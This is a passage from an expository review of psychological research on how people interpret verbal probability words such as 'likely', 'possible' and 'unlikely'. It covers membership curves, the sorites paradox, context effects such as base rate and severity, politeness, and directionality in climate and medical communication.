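For some people, the curve for "likely" rises because the word fits better the higher the chance, so it works as "at least fairly probable". For others, the curve has a peak because the word implies some doubt and fits a near-certain event poorly. A later study of "very good chance" found a similar split, with 44 percent of the curves rising and another 44 percent having a peak. Kipper and Jameson (1994), in *Semantics and Pragmatics of Vague Probability Expressions*, measured curves for 29 German adverb phrases and modal verb forms and found that they fell largely into three fairly uniform classes.

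The limited range of the spinners may have affected some of these results. The spinners for high phrases stopped at 95 percent, so a curve that seems to rise all the way may turn down above that, as Budescu and Wallsten point out. The spinners for "possible" ran only from 32 to 77 percent, so a student who used the word for small chances could not have shown it. This may be why "possible" has so many irregular curves.

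Adding "very" to a probability word usually removes any peak from its curve. In the two-spinner data, half of the 20 curves for the plain words had a peak, but only two of the 20 curves for the same words with "very" did, and nearly all the rest rose or fell to the end of the scale. Lotfi Zadeh, who founded fuzzy set theory, suggested that "very" squares each membership, which would leave a peak where it was. In the invented curve for "likely", the membership at 0.6 would drop from 0.6 to 0.36, but the membership at 0.7 would stay at 1, so 70 percent would remain a perfect example of "very likely". Squaring did describe seven of the ten cases in which the plain word's curve already rose or fell all the way. A rival proposal, that "very" shifts the whole curve by a fixed amount, described none of them. "Rather" had no consistent effect, so someone who writes "rather likely" can't count on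 it to shift readers' estimates in either direction.

### How wide one person's range is

Wallsten and colleagues also asked people for the lowest and highest probability each phrase could stand for. The median range was about 10 percentage points for "almost certain" and "almost impossible" and more than 50 for "possible". In 1991 Hamm asked 65 people the same question about 19 phrases. The median range was wider than 10 points for 14 of them and zero only for "absolutely impossible", "toss-up" and "absolutely certain". Curves for "toss-up" and "even odds" were also narrow and steep, so the method does not make every phrase look vague.

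In the experiment in which 20 people described spinners with 111 different phrases, each person saw every spinner six times and often used one phrase for several spinners. In about half the cases, the probabilities described with a phrase varied more within one person than between people. Other studies found much larger differences between people than within one person, but they mostly asked for a single number. People who are asked for one number twice can report the best-fitting value both times, which makes them seem much more precise than their choice of words does.

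Numbers are somewhat vague too. Shapiro and Wallsten had people mark the best, lowest and highest positions for words and for numbers on a line with no figures on it. The gap between lowest and highest was smaller for numbers, but not zero. People in the spinner experiment also gave the same percentage to more than one disc, though some of them may have misjudged how much of the disc was coloured. Budescu and Wallsten expected people to read "70 percent" more strictly if they knew it came from a long record of frequencies rather than someone's opinion, but they knew of no evidence for this.

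### Ambiguity, ignorance and error

An ambiguous word has separate meanings, and a speaker can remove the ambiguity by saying which one they mean. "Possible" may be ambiguous, because people use it both for anything that isn't ruled out and for a middling chance. A speaker who says they mean a middling chance removes that ambiguity, but "middling" is still vague.

The spinners remove most of a person's ignorance about the event, which is separate from the vagueness of the word. Someone who can see that 60 percent of a disc is yellow knows the chance of landing on yellow, but may still be unsure whether that chance counts as "likely", and studying the disc further will not settle it.

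Error is harder to separate from vagueness, because both make a person's answers inconsistent. But careless mistakes happen everywhere on the scale, while vagueness makes answers inconsistent only near a boundary. *Are Semantic Representations Stable?* (2026), by Sarafoglou, Haaf, Szymanik and others, uses this difference in a statistical model of how people judge sentences with quantifiers such as "most" and "more than half". The model gives each person a threshold for each quantifier, an amount of vagueness around it and a rate of error. It was applied to 63 people who had done the task twice. Their thresholds had moved by the second time, but each person's thresholds stayed in the same order. So stable test-retest results over a day or two, like those of the spinner studies, don't show that a person's boundaries are permanent.

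Budescu and Wallsten argue that an unspecified chance differs from one given as a probability distribution over chances, and that the many theorists who represent vague uncertainty as such a distribution miss this difference. Suppose a fair coin decides whether you spin a disc that is 60 percent yellow or one that is 80 percent yellow. Your chance of yellow is 70 percent, the average of the two. But if a friend tells you that yellow is "likely", and the word fits 60 and 80 percent fairly well, you can't average them in the same way. The memberships measure how well the word fits each chance, not how probable it is that your friend had that chance in mind. A listener could turn the curve into such probabilities by adding assumptions about how often each chance comes up and when people say "likely". W is therefore a summary of the word and needn't equal the chance that a listener should bet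 on.

### A sorites argument for "likely"

Hesitation near the boundary also creates a logical puzzle, the sorites, named after the Greek word for a heap. Its original version asks how many grains a person can take from a heap before it stops being one. For "likely", imagine a spinner cut into 1,000 equal sectors:

1. If 950 sectors are yellow, the pointer is likely to land on yellow.
2. For any number n, if the pointer is likely to land on yellow with n yellow sectors, it is also likely to with n − 1.
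3. Therefore, if 50 sectors are yellow, the pointer is likely to land on yellow.

Repainting one sector at a time reduces the yellow sectors from 950 to 50 in 900 steps, and each step is valid in ordinary logic. The conclusion that the pointer is likely to land on yellow with 50 yellow sectors is false, since the chance is only 5 percent. The starting premise is plainly true, so the error should be in the step premise. But if that premise is false, ordinary logic implies that for some n the pointer is likely to land on yellow with n yellow sectors but not with n − 1. It is hard to believe that one sector in a thousand could make that difference.

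Epistemicists accept that "likely" has an exact boundary. The best-known of them, the philosopher Timothy Williamson, holds that nobody can know where it is. On his account, the way people use the word fixes the boundary, and a tiny change in that use would have moved it. Anyone who guessed its position correctly would therefore be right by luck, which isn't knowledge. This view keeps ordinary logic intact and explains why the step premise seems true, since we never know of a case in which it fails. Critics doubt that the loose habits of millions of speakers could set the boundary at 583 sectors rather than 584.

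Supervaluationists, following Kit Fine, hold that the way people use "likely" doesn't settle where its boundary lies. The word can be made precise in many acceptable ways, and a sentence is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. "The pointer is likely to land on yellow" might then be neither true nor false with 580 yellow sectors. The step premise is false, because each way of making the word precise puts a boundary somewhere. Oddly, "some number of sectors is the boundary" is true, although it is not true of any particular number that it is the boundary. The theory also has to say which ways of making the word precise are acceptable, and that seems to be vague too.

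Degree theorists hold that a sentence can be partly true. Suppose "the pointer is likely to land on yellow" is completely true with 700 or more yellow sectors and completely false with 500 or fewer, and its truth falls by 0.005 with each sector lost in between. On a standard rule, an "if" sentence falls short of full truth by the amount that truth drops from its first half to its second. Each step of the argument is then at least 0.995 true, and the small losses add up to a false conclusion. This explains why each step is tempting. But the theory has trouble with combined sentences, such as the claim that yellow is likely with 590 yellow sectors and not likely with 600. The first half is 0.45 true and the second 0.5, so the usual rule makes the whole claim 0.45 true, the same as its weaker half. Yet the claim is absurd, because nobody could sensibly call the smaller chance likely and the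 larger one not likely. Some degree theorists answer this kind of objection, which Fine raised, by giving up the rule.

All three views can explain membership curves, although the curves look like evidence for the degree theory. An epistemicist can say that people give middling ratings when they are unsure which side of the boundary a chance falls on. A supervaluationist can say that the rating for a chance follows the share of the word's acceptable precise meanings that include that chance. *Measurement of Membership Functions*, a review of the methods, stresses that how someone interprets the curve affects how it should be measured.

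The ratings also measure something other than truth. In the invented curve, "likely" has a membership of 0 at certainty. Yet if the whole disc is yellow, "the pointer is likely to land on yellow" seems misleadingly weak but still true. In one study, 67 percent of the curves for "unlikely" had a peak, so for most people the word fits a somewhat larger chance better than one very close to zero. But a one-in-a-million event still seems unlikely.

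Asking people whether a sentence is true avoids that problem but doesn't settle the question. In the model of Sarafoglou and colleagues, a sentence is true only above a person's threshold, and just above it the person still often answers "false". Earlier models put the threshold at the point where the person answers "true" half the time. When a phrase is very vague for someone, the two definitions can give very different thresholds. The same answers to "more than half" can put the threshold at 50 percent on the first definition and at about 80 on the second. Sarafoglou and colleagues say that the data hardly favor either definition, so they chose the one that fits semantic theory better. Judgments of combined sentences, like the one about 590 and 600 sectors, would be more useful than either kind of data, because the usual degree theory leads to a prediction there that is incompatible with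 the other two views.

### Whether curves miss what words do

Moxey and Sanford (2000), in *Communicating quantities*, argue that words for amounts and chances are not neutral. The words carry presuppositions and assumed norms, and speakers choose them to fit the inferences they are drawing. Moxey and Sanford suggest that people prefer words to numbers because human reasoning is based on arguments, and doubt that the reason is a liking for vagueness. *New Perspectives on the Expression of Quantity* likewise rejects the view that such words are just vague ways of giving information that numbers would give better. If this is right, two phrases could have identical curves and still differ in meaning. In an earlier work, Moxey and Sanford also raised a problem with the measurements, which is that people who see a phrase with no context may each imagine a different one.

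Budescu and Wallsten accept much of this. They agree that people probably use these phrases to communicate more than a rough position on a scale. They also hold that a phrase shown alone on a screen still has a context, and admit that they did not stress enough that each curve belongs to the context in which it was measured. They claim only that the curves capture the part of a word's meaning that concerns quantity. The reaction-time study supports this. For 87 percent of the people in its first experiment, the words and numbers could be placed in order along a single line, which would be surprising if the other things a word conveys often interfered with judgments of size. But people in that experiment judged only which expression was higher or lower and by what ratio, and the curves' other successes came from judgments of spinners and gambles. These results show that a curve predicts how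 large a chance a person takes a word to mean, but they don't explain why a speaker chose that word over another with the same curve.

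## How context changes the number

The number a reader gives a probability word also depends on what the word describes and who uses it. Researchers study this by keeping the phrase the same and changing the event, the seriousness of the outcome or the speaker.

### How common the event is

Researchers have most often studied the effect of the *base rate*, which is how common a kind of event is before anyone knows the details of a particular case. Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox (1986), in *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions*, first tested professional weather forecasters. The US National Weather Service lets its forecasters use "chance" only for a 30, 40 or 50 percent probability of rain or snow. The researchers gave them medical statements that used the word. For the chance that an ankle twisted in a soccer game was sprained rather than broken,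 the forecasters' average answer was 39 percent. For the chance of life-threatening effects from a flu shot, it was 18 percent, well below the range the word covers in their own forecasts.

A sprain is much more common than a dangerous reaction to a vaccine, but it is also much less serious, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference mattered. In a second experiment, students judged forecasts with matched content that differed only in the event's base rate, meaning how probable it was beforehand, as estimated by a separate group. Budescu and Wallsten report that a higher base rate raised the average reading across nine expressions by more than 11 percentage points. That is about the same as the standard deviation between people for "likely" in Kucharski's quiz. The effect was much stronger for high and middling words, such as "likely" and "possible", than for low ones such as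 "improbable".

### How bad the outcome is

Severity is harder to study because serious illnesses are usually rarer than mild ones. Weber and Hilton (1990), in *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words*, asked people what probability a doctor had in mind when using a phrase such as "slight chance" about warts, stomach ulcers or skin cancer. According to Patt and Schrag's *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability* (2003), people at first gave lower numbers for the more serious conditions, perhaps because they were thinking of how rare those conditions are. Once they learned that the conditions were equally common, their numbers rose with severity but fell again for conditions that threaten life. Weber and Hilton also found strong effects of context that neither severity nor base rate explained.

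Other researchers have found that severity has no effect, or the opposite effect. Sutherland, Lockwood and colleagues questioned 100 patients for *Communicating probabilistic information to cancer patients* (1991). The patients gave similar numbers whether a phrase described the chance of death or of illness as a side effect of a blood transfusion. Merz, Druzdzel and Mazur found that some expressions got lower numbers when the outcome was worse, but Budescu and Wallsten point out that this could be because severe outcomes are rare.

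Patt and Schrag tested speakers as well as listeners. Half of their 152 students played television weather presenters who knew that an event had a 10 percent chance and had to pick a phrase for it. The other half played viewers who heard that the event was "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely" and had to pick a range of probabilities. The event was either a devastating hurricane hitting Boston or some early snow flurries. The presenters chose stronger words for the hurricane, but the viewers gave it lower numbers. The viewers' most common answer was 1 to 10 percent for the hurricane and 10 to 33 percent for the snow. Patt and Schrag think that people expect speakers to exaggerate the chance of a disaster, and so infer a lower probability from the same words. The viewers may also have thought that a hurricane in Boston was rarer than early snow.

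### Softening bad news

Bonnefon and Villejoubert's *Tactful or Doubtful?* (2006) attributes the severity effect to politeness. People often use probability words to spare someone's feelings, as in "Your bad breath is possibly the reason people shun you," where "possibly" softens the criticism and does not express doubt. The paper cites a count of American speech in which 39 percent of the probability terms were used this way. The worse the news, the more reason a doctor has to soften it, so a patient who hears "possibly" about a grave illness may decide that the doctor is fairly sure and is being kind.

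To test this, they asked people in France to imagine their family doctor telling them they would "possibly" suffer from insomnia soon, and also that they would "possibly" suffer from deafness. Both conditions had an incidence of about 4 percent in the French population. For each condition, people rated how well each of ten percentages, from 10 to 100, matched what the doctor thought. Then they said whether the doctor had used "possibly" out of uncertainty or tact. The analysis covered the 810 people who did not consider insomnia the worse news. The table gives the average of the percentages that people rated highest.

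| How people understood "possibly" | Insomnia | Deafness |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor was unsure | 57% (669 people) | 55% (324 people) |
| The doctor was being tactful | 71% (141 people) | 74% (486 people) |
| Everyone | 59% | 67% |

Severity raised the average by 8 points, nearly all of it because more people thought the doctor was being tactful about deafness (60 percent) than about insomnia (17 percent). If only 17 percent had thought so for deafness, its average would have been about 58 percent, practically the same as for insomnia. The 295 people who thought the doctor was unsure both times gave 57 percent for insomnia and 56 percent for deafness.

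The design leaves some doubt about cause and effect, because people chose their own explanation after giving their ratings. Someone who had just given deafness a high number may have picked "tact" to account for it. But the account also predicts how speakers will behave, which researchers can check separately. Sirota and Juanchich (2015), in *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory*, asked 132 Americans to imagine telling a friend that the friend's second-hand car had a 50 percent chance of breaking down, and that the friend's shares had a 50 percent chance of losing value. For each piece of news, they picked one of seven phrases to tell the friend and then gave a reason. About two in five of the reasons were tact or fear of being wrong. People who gave those reasons chose a phrase that understated the risk 41 percent of the time, against 10 percent for people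 who only wanted to pass on the probability. Both groups overstated the risk about a third of the time, and a few people explained that it was better to be safe than sorry.

A patient expects a doctor to play down a risk out of tact, while a television viewer expects a presenter to exaggerate it. Both may be correcting for what they think the speaker did. If so, the effect of severity should change direction with the speaker, which might explain why the findings conflict. A direct test would have a doctor and a broadcaster use the same phrase about the same danger.

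### Good outcomes, rival outcomes and other people's words

People tend to give a phrase a higher number when the outcome is good. Mullet and Rivet found this for 24 French expressions about children passing or failing at school, though the difference might come from a belief that most children pass. Cohen and Wallsten used lotteries that depended on spinners, and for most people and most words, the inferred probability was higher when the spinner could win them money than when it could lose them money. This is better evidence that the value of the outcome matters, because a payoff does not change how often a spinner lands on a colour. The result also fits badly with the politeness account, which predicts a higher number for bad news, but it is a weak test of that account because people have no reason to be tactful about a spinner.

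The number of possible outcomes also affects the probabilities people attach to a phrase. Tsao and Wallsten measured people's membership functions for the same phrases with two possible outcomes and with four. The curve for "even chance" peaked at about 50 percent with two outcomes and 25 percent with four. Phrases for high probabilities also fitted lower probabilities better when there were four outcomes. These shifts make sense if people compare a chance with the share each outcome would have if all were equally likely. In a four-way election, a candidate with a 40 percent chance is well above the equal share of 25 percent, so "a good chance" seems natural. The phrase seems less natural in a two-way election, where the equal share is 50 percent.

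Teigen found that Norwegians were as ready to use high-probability phrases for outcomes with many alternatives as for outcomes with few. He concluded that people overestimate probabilities more as the number of possible outcomes grows. Budescu and Wallsten prefer the explanation that people use these phrases for lower probabilities when there are more outcomes. Tsao and Wallsten's curves support the second explanation, but Teigen's result alone fits both.

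People also read other people's probability words differently from their own. Budescu and Wallsten had forecasters describe spinners to people who were bidding on gambles, and asked both sides to translate the words into numbers. The receivers' numbers were generally closer to 50 percent than the senders'. Fillenbaum and colleagues found the same shift in membership functions, which were also wider for phrases other people had chosen than for phrases people chose themselves. Some caution is reasonable, because a listener who doesn't know how strongly the speaker uses "almost certain" has to allow for a range of meanings, and near the end of the scale most of that range lies towards the middle.

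### What "likely" means to an avalanche forecaster

Avalanche forecasters use probability words to describe an event that is rare on any one slope and can kill. Ebert, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, asked 19 of the 24 active forecasters at the Scottish Avalanche Information Service what the words in the scale's official descriptions meant to them. The description of the second-highest of the five danger levels includes the words "triggering is likely". The forecasters' estimates of how many slopes out of 100 would avalanche in that case ranged from 8 to 64, with an average of 48, and ten of the 19 answered 50 or fewer. Estimates ranged from 2 to 50 for "possible" and from 28 to 90 for "very likely".

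The context explains only part of these low numbers. Ebert and colleagues also randomly assigned people who use the forecasts to different forms of the question. Those asked about slopes out of 100, as the forecasters were, put "likely" at 50 on average, while those who gave a percentage chance or a degree of certainty put it at about 64. The wording of the question therefore accounts for about 14 of the 23 points between the first group and the people in Kucharski's quiz, who averaged 73.

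Ebert and colleagues suggest that some forecasters regard even a 10 percent chance of an avalanche as high, or know how low the real figures are. One published estimate is that the chance of setting off an avalanche is no more than 10 percent at the danger level described as "likely". The forecaster who said 8 may have been thinking of such a figure. Most of the others gave far higher numbers, so knowing about avalanches did not lead them to replace the ordinary meaning of "likely" with the real frequency.

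### A different meaning or a different estimate

A base rate could change the number in two ways. The word's meaning may shift, as "tall" requires more height in a basketball player than in a child. Or the word may keep its meaning, and the reader combines it with prior knowledge. Someone who hears that snow is "probable" in October might start with the word's usual number and lower it because October snow is rare. Both explanations predict that people will give a higher number for a more common event, so the base-rate experiments alone can't distinguish between them.

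A better test is to tell people the probability and ask which words fit it. Since they don't have to infer the probability, a phrase with a stable meaning should fit a known 30 percent equally well whatever the event. Tsao and Wallsten's curves come from judgments of this kind, and they moved when the number of outcomes changed. Context therefore seems to change the meaning of at least one phrase, "even chance".

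One study found the opposite with exact numbers. In *The interpretation of "likely" depends on context, but "70%" is 70% — right?* (1999), Windschitl and Weber told people that a traveller to either Calcutta or Honolulu had a 30 percent chance of catching a mild form of malaria. Patt and Schrag report that people used weaker words for Honolulu, such as "quite unlikely" rather than "somewhat unlikely". If people had judged the chance against what is normal for the place, 30 percent should have seemed high for Honolulu and got the stronger words. Those who had read about Calcutta also remembered a higher percentage later. So prior knowledge affected how probable the illness seemed even when people had the exact figure. Windschitl and Weber argue that this can happen because malaria fits people's image of Calcutta better than their image of Honolulu, whatever they believe about base rates.

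If readers combine the word with prior knowledge, the simplest way would be to average the two. The group results of Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox fit this pattern, with each reading between the word's usual value and the base rate, but a group can produce this pattern even when none of its members average. Suppose that eight people in ten always read "possible" as 50 percent, and the other two ignore the word and give the base rate. The group's average is 44 percent for an event with a base rate of 20 percent, and 56 percent for one with a base rate of 80 percent. Ten people who each gave the word four times as much weight as the base rate would produce the same averages.

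Shapiro and Wallsten could check this because they had the same people judge the base rates and interpret the phrases. According to Budescu and Wallsten, the individual answers suggested that the averaging might be an artefact of pooling people. Relatively few people seemed to use base rates when they interpreted low phrases. Shapiro and Wallsten explain this by proposing that low phrases cover only the narrow range below a neutral point, which is never above 50 percent and is often much lower. A fixed-weight average can't produce this pattern, because it would move every phrase by the same amount for the same change in base rate. Shapiro and Wallsten also found base-rate effects for numbers, which are hard to explain by a change in the meaning of words. To settle the matter for a given phrase, researchers would need each person's base rate for the event, their reading of the phrase, and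 their judgment of how well the phrase fits a known chance of that event.

### Why more context can mean more disagreement

Beyth-Marom's forecasters agreed less about most phrases when they read them in context. Brun and Teigen found the same in two studies, which Wallsten and Budescu (1995) describe in *A review of human linguistic probability processing* as using college students. Moxey and Sanford point out that people imagine their own context for an isolated phrase. That may be one reason people disagree about it, but if it were the main reason, they should agree more when they all read the same passage.

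Beyth-Marom offered three possible reasons why people disagree more about a probability phrase when it appears in a passage. A passage contains other vague expressions, such as "hostile activities", which readers also interpret differently. Readers may report their own opinion of the event instead of what the phrase means. They may also differ over how good or bad the outcome would be. The base-rate findings make the second reason plausible, because people who disagree about how common an event is would then disagree more about a phrase that describes it.

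Context does not always have this effect. Timmermans found that experienced and trainee internists and surgeons interpreted probability terms similarly when the terms described symptoms, perhaps because doctors share a lot of knowledge about symptoms. Hamm found that people agreed more about what 19 phrases meant when they saw them ordered from low to high than in random order. Seeing more phrases does not seem to be enough on its own. When Fillenbaum and colleagues added phrases such as "very likely" and "toss-up" to a short list, the curves for the original words kept their position and width, though people less often judged those words the best for an event.

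## What a word implies besides a probability

Two phrases can stand for the same chance and still lead people to different decisions. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022) describes an experiment about a patient considering a new and controversial migraine treatment. Nearly all participants who were told there was "some possibility" that it would help recommended trying it, compared with only a third of those told it was "quite uncertain" that it would help. The researchers assumed that both phrases described a chance of 30 to 35 percent. Among participants given a numerical probability instead, 58 percent recommended the treatment.

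### Reasons for and reasons against

The two phrases differ in *directionality*, which is whether a phrase draws attention to an event happening or not happening. The psychologist Karl Halvor Teigen introduced the idea in 1988 and developed it with Wibecke Brun. Teigen and Brun (2003) call "probable" and "possible" positive, and "not certain" and "doubtful" negative.

Researchers find a phrase's direction by asking people to finish a sentence. "It is unlikely that the area will flood, because ..." usually gets a reason against a flood, such as a dry year. "There is a small chance that the area will flood, because ..." tends to get a reason for one, such as heavy rain. People seldom give both kinds of reason unless the phrase points both ways, as "a fifty-fifty chance" does. Numbers have a less clear direction than words. Teigen reports that people explained a 30 percent chance with reasons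 for the event about half the time.

A phrase's direction is separate from whether the outcome is good or bad. "A high risk of death" points towards death, and "it is unlikely that you have been infected" points away from infection, although the second is better news. A phrase can also point away from an event without containing "not" or "un-", as in "the likelihood is low".

Whether a speaker chooses a positive or a negative phrase often depends on what someone expected beforehand. When a probability has risen from 30 to 60 percent, people tend to call the event "probable", but when it has fallen from 90 to 60 percent, they tend to call it "not certain". The phrase can therefore give a listener a clue about whether the probability rose or fell, which the figure of 60 percent alone would not.

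### "Few" and "a few"

Quantifiers show the same contrast. *Complement set focus after positive quantifiers* (Poirier, Upadhyay and Klin, 2025) discusses two sentences from Moxey and Sanford's work in the 1980s. After "A few of the fans went to the match", a sentence beginning with "They" is usually about the fans who went, as in "They enjoyed the game greatly." After "Few of the fans went to the match", people often write about the fans who stayed away, as in "They watched it at home on TV instead." Yet when researchers asked what proportion each quantifier stood for, the answers were similar, at 13 percent for "few" and 15 percent for "a few".

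Sanford, Dawydiak and Moxey (2007), in *A Unified Account of Quantifer Perspective Effects in Discourse*, suggest that a negative quantifier gives one amount and implies that a larger one might have been expected. "Few fans" would then mean a small number of fans, and fewer than one might have thought, which makes people wonder about the missing ones. Moxey (2009), in *The Presupposition-Denial Theory of Complement Set focus*, gives the example of a patient who may agree to a medical intervention on hearing that "few people die" after it, but would not be persuaded by "a few people die".

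The sense of a shortfall depends on what readers expected as well as on the word. Poirier and colleagues gave students the last line of a story and asked them to write the three sentences before it. The students explained why the number was so low in 55 percent of the stories ending with a "few" line, 29 percent of those with "a few" and 4 percent of those with "many". In a later experiment, readers learned that "a few" pupils had got into a college-level programme, then read a line that fitted the rejected pupils. They read that line about 150 milliseconds faster if the story was set at an excellent school, where they would have expected many to get in.

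### Eight experiments on climate forecasts

The most thorough recent test of directionality is *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025), which reports eight experiments with 4,150 people on forecasts of global warming. The researchers studied "unlikely" because the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses it for chances below 33 percent.

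In the first two experiments, each person did four tasks. They translated a phrase into a percentage. They completed a flood forecast by choosing between a reason for a flood ("It is close to the river") and a reason against one ("It is far from the river"). They judged whether a scientist who used the phrase in a television discussion agreed with the other scientists. Finally, they looked at a graph of sea-level projections and chose an amount to complete a sentence such as "It is unlikely that the sea level will rise by ...".

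| Phrase | Average translation | Chose the reason against | Thought the scientist disagreed | Picked a rise outside the projected range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1 (301 people)** | | | | |
| Unlikely | 19% | 91% | 53% | 61% |
| The likelihood is low | 18% | 86% | 35% | 40% |
| A small probability | 15% | 43% | 26% | 21% |
| A small possibility | 15% | 21% | 22% | 23% |
| **Experiment 2 (481 people)** | | | | |
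| Unlikely | 24% | 97% | 48% | 60% |
| A small possibility | 19% | 20% | 22% | 11% |

A difference in probability can't explain these results. In both experiments people gave "unlikely" a slightly higher number than "a small possibility", so if only the number mattered, they should have offered more reasons for a flood for "unlikely". Responses to "a small probability" were closer to an even split, perhaps because "probability" points towards the event while "small" points away from it.

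The wording also changed how many scientists people thought would agree. In the fifth experiment, 802 people read a projection from the climate panel and estimated how many of 100 climate scientists would agree with it. The average estimate was 42 for "it is unlikely global warming will reach 3 °C", 59 for "there is a small probability" and 62 for "there is a 10–33% probability". Rewording the first statement as "it is likely that global warming will not reach 3 °C" did not raise the average, which was 40.

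Juanchich and colleagues conclude that negative phrases make scientists seem divided. But a low estimate of agreement may also mean that people thought most scientists would reject the statement. Someone who believes that scientists expect severe warming could well suppose that few of them would call a 3 °C rise unlikely. The sixth experiment fits this explanation. In forecasts of British temperatures, "unlikely" clearly lowered the estimates when the forecast was based on low emissions and the rise was one that people already expected, but it made no significant difference when the rise was much larger. For winter rain and snow, the wording had no significant overall effect on perceived agreement.

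The wording also did not change how worried people were. In the fifth experiment, average concern about climate change was between 2.6 and 2.8 on a four-point scale for all four statements. In the sixth, the researchers instead asked how much concern and action the statement was meant to trigger, and people gave higher ratings to "a small probability". They recognised that a speaker who says "unlikely" is playing down the danger, but there is no evidence that this made them less worried.

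### The landslide game

Wording did affect decisions in an earlier experiment. In *Negations in uncertainty lexicon affect attention, decision-making and trust*, Juanchich, Shepherd and Sirota (2020) had 55 people play a landslide expert who had to decide, for each of 48 forecasts, whether to evacuate an area. Players gained 20 points for a correct evacuation and lost 5 for a needless one. Not evacuating lost them 50 points if there was a landslide and gained them nothing otherwise. Half of the forecasts used the climate panel's terms, such as "very unlikely", and half used positive versions, such as "a very small probability".

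Players evacuated more often when the wording was positive. They failed to evacuate before a landslide in 6 percent of decisions, compared with 11 percent with the panel's terms, but they evacuated needlessly in 31 percent, compared with 17 percent. With these payoffs, evacuating is the better choice whenever the chance of a landslide is above about 7 percent, so players earned more points with the positive wording even though they made more mistakes. They would have earned fewer points with it than with the panel's terms if a needless evacuation had lost them as many points as a missed landslide.

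The players' translations of the two sets of phrases did not differ significantly, but with 55 people that is weak evidence that the phrases meant the same number. A larger test with 198 British students found no difference for the three lowest levels, which is more reassuring, although "evenly likely" got a higher number than "about as likely as not".

### Calling something unlikely that never happened

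The last column of the table shows people using "unlikely" for a sea level rise that none of the projections included. In the second experiment, the graph showed how many of 200 climate models predicted each rise from 50 to 90 centimetres, and 60 percent of people still completed the "unlikely" sentence with a figure outside that range. Most people could read the graph, and they chose such figures as often as those who couldn't.

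Earlier studies had found the same with everyday quantities. When a test of 100 computer batteries shows that they last between 1.5 and 3.5 hours, people tend to say that a battery is "certain" to last 1.5 hours, that 3.5 hours is "possible", and that a longer time no battery reached, such as four hours, is "unlikely". Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen (2023), in *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes (not extreme ones)*, consider several explanations. One is that people silently add "at least" or "at most". That explains "certain", because every battery lasted at least 1.5 hours, but not "unlikely", because no battery lasted at least four hours either. Another is that extreme values are more interesting to talk about, and people did rate them as more interesting.

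Directionality suggests a further explanation. Someone who calls an outcome unlikely is arguing against it, and the easiest outcome to argue against is one with no support in the data. The sea-level experiment provides almost no evidence for this explanation. Of the people who picked a figure outside the range, 46 percent thought the scientist disagreed with colleagues, against 30 percent of the others. But most of those who picked such a figure had read "unlikely", and if the two answers had been related only through the wording, the shares would still have been about 44 and 30 percent.

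Translating "unlikely" as 20 percent is safer for an event that either happens or doesn't, such as a flood, than for an amount, where the word may mean only that the figure lies beyond the end of the expected range. If none of 100 batteries lasted four hours, the chance that the next one will is probably below 3 percent, so a listener who hears that four hours is "unlikely" and thinks of 20 percent will be far too high. In one study, the same people called a 45-centimetre rise in sea level "possible" when it had a 10 percent frequency on a graph, then put its chance at 50 percent.

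When Juanchich and colleagues let 114 British residents fill in both the phrase and the battery life, only about 15 percent of the usable answers named an extreme value. Most people predicted the most common result, but they still overestimated how likely it was.

### Other things a phrase gives away

Teigen lists several other things that probability words convey, including where the uncertainty comes from. "I am uncertain" describes the speaker's knowledge, while "it is uncertain" describes the world. In one study, people trusted a manager who said "it is very uncertain" more than one who said "I am very uncertain".

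Other words show whether the speaker wants the outcome. People speak of a "risk" of something bad and a "hope" of something good. "It is quite doubtful that you will miss the train" sounds odd because it suggests that the listener is trying to miss it. Such words can affect people's judgment even when they have the exact number. People judged a complication that affected 2 patients in 1,000 to be worse when it was called a "high risk" than a "low risk".

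### Is the number the meaning?

If "unlikely" and "a small possibility" translate to nearly the same number but lead to different inferences and choices, it isn't obvious that the number is what they mean. Someone who thinks it is can attribute the differences to what a speaker suggests by using each phrase, which the philosopher Paul Grice separated from what a sentence says. A speaker can usually take back a suggestion without contradiction. "A flood is unlikely, but the river is close and it could happen" is a good forecast, even though it gives a reason to expect a flood, whereas "A flood is unlikely, and its chance is 80 percent" contradicts itself. On this view the two phrases are like "half full" and "half empty", which describe the same amount of water and differ only in what the speaker was comparing it with.

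However, direction seems to belong to the words themselves. In an earlier study that Poirier and colleagues describe, a line about rejected pupils was equally easy to read after "few" whether the story had led readers to expect few successes or many. If "few" only suggested a shortfall, a story that led readers to expect few successes should have cancelled that suggestion. "Unlikely" and "a small possibility" also can't replace each other in an explanation. "A flood is unlikely because the river is far away" makes sense, but "there is a small possibility of a flood because the river is far away" seems to mean that the distance creates the danger. Someone who thinks the words mean only a number can reply that "the glass is half full because I drank some" sounds just as wrong. But anyone who gives that reply accepts that speakers know a regular difference between the words, and it is hard to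 see why that knowledge shouldn't count as part of their meaning.

Budescu, Karelitz and Wallsten (2003), in *Predicting the directionality of probability words from their membership functions*, tested whether a phrase's direction can be predicted from the probabilities it fits. Participants rated how well each phrase fit different probabilities, which gave its membership function, and completed sentences that showed its direction. The membership functions did predict direction, and the relation held across contexts. Curves for positive phrases peaked above 0.5 and those for negative phrases below it. The study found only limited support for the idea that strong modifiers intensify a phrase's direction.

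In *Communicating Likelihood and Managing Face*, Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2005) object that the curves themselves change with context. The median peak for "probably" was 0.66 in neutral statements and 0.85 in criticisms and impositions, where people may take the word as politeness. This does not refute the 2003 result that the relation between curve and direction is stable. Both peaks are above 0.5, so "probably" would be positive under the rule in either case.

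"A small possibility" is a more serious problem for the rule. Its average translation was 15 percent in one climate experiment and 19 in the other, so its curve almost certainly peaks well below 0.5, yet about four people in five completed it with a reason the flood might happen. The rule may work for most phrases because English mostly uses negative words for low chances. In that case the curve predicts direction without explaining it, and a description of a phrase's meaning has to include both a range of probabilities and a direction. A stricter test would measure curves and reasons in the same people for phrases that break the pattern, such as "a slight possibility" at the low end and "not completely certain" at the high end.

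## Whether to speak in words or in numbers

A probability word conveys a direction and often some of the speaker's attitude, but it leaves the listener unsure of the probability. Many people seem to accept this when speaking but mind it when listening.

### Giving words and asking for numbers

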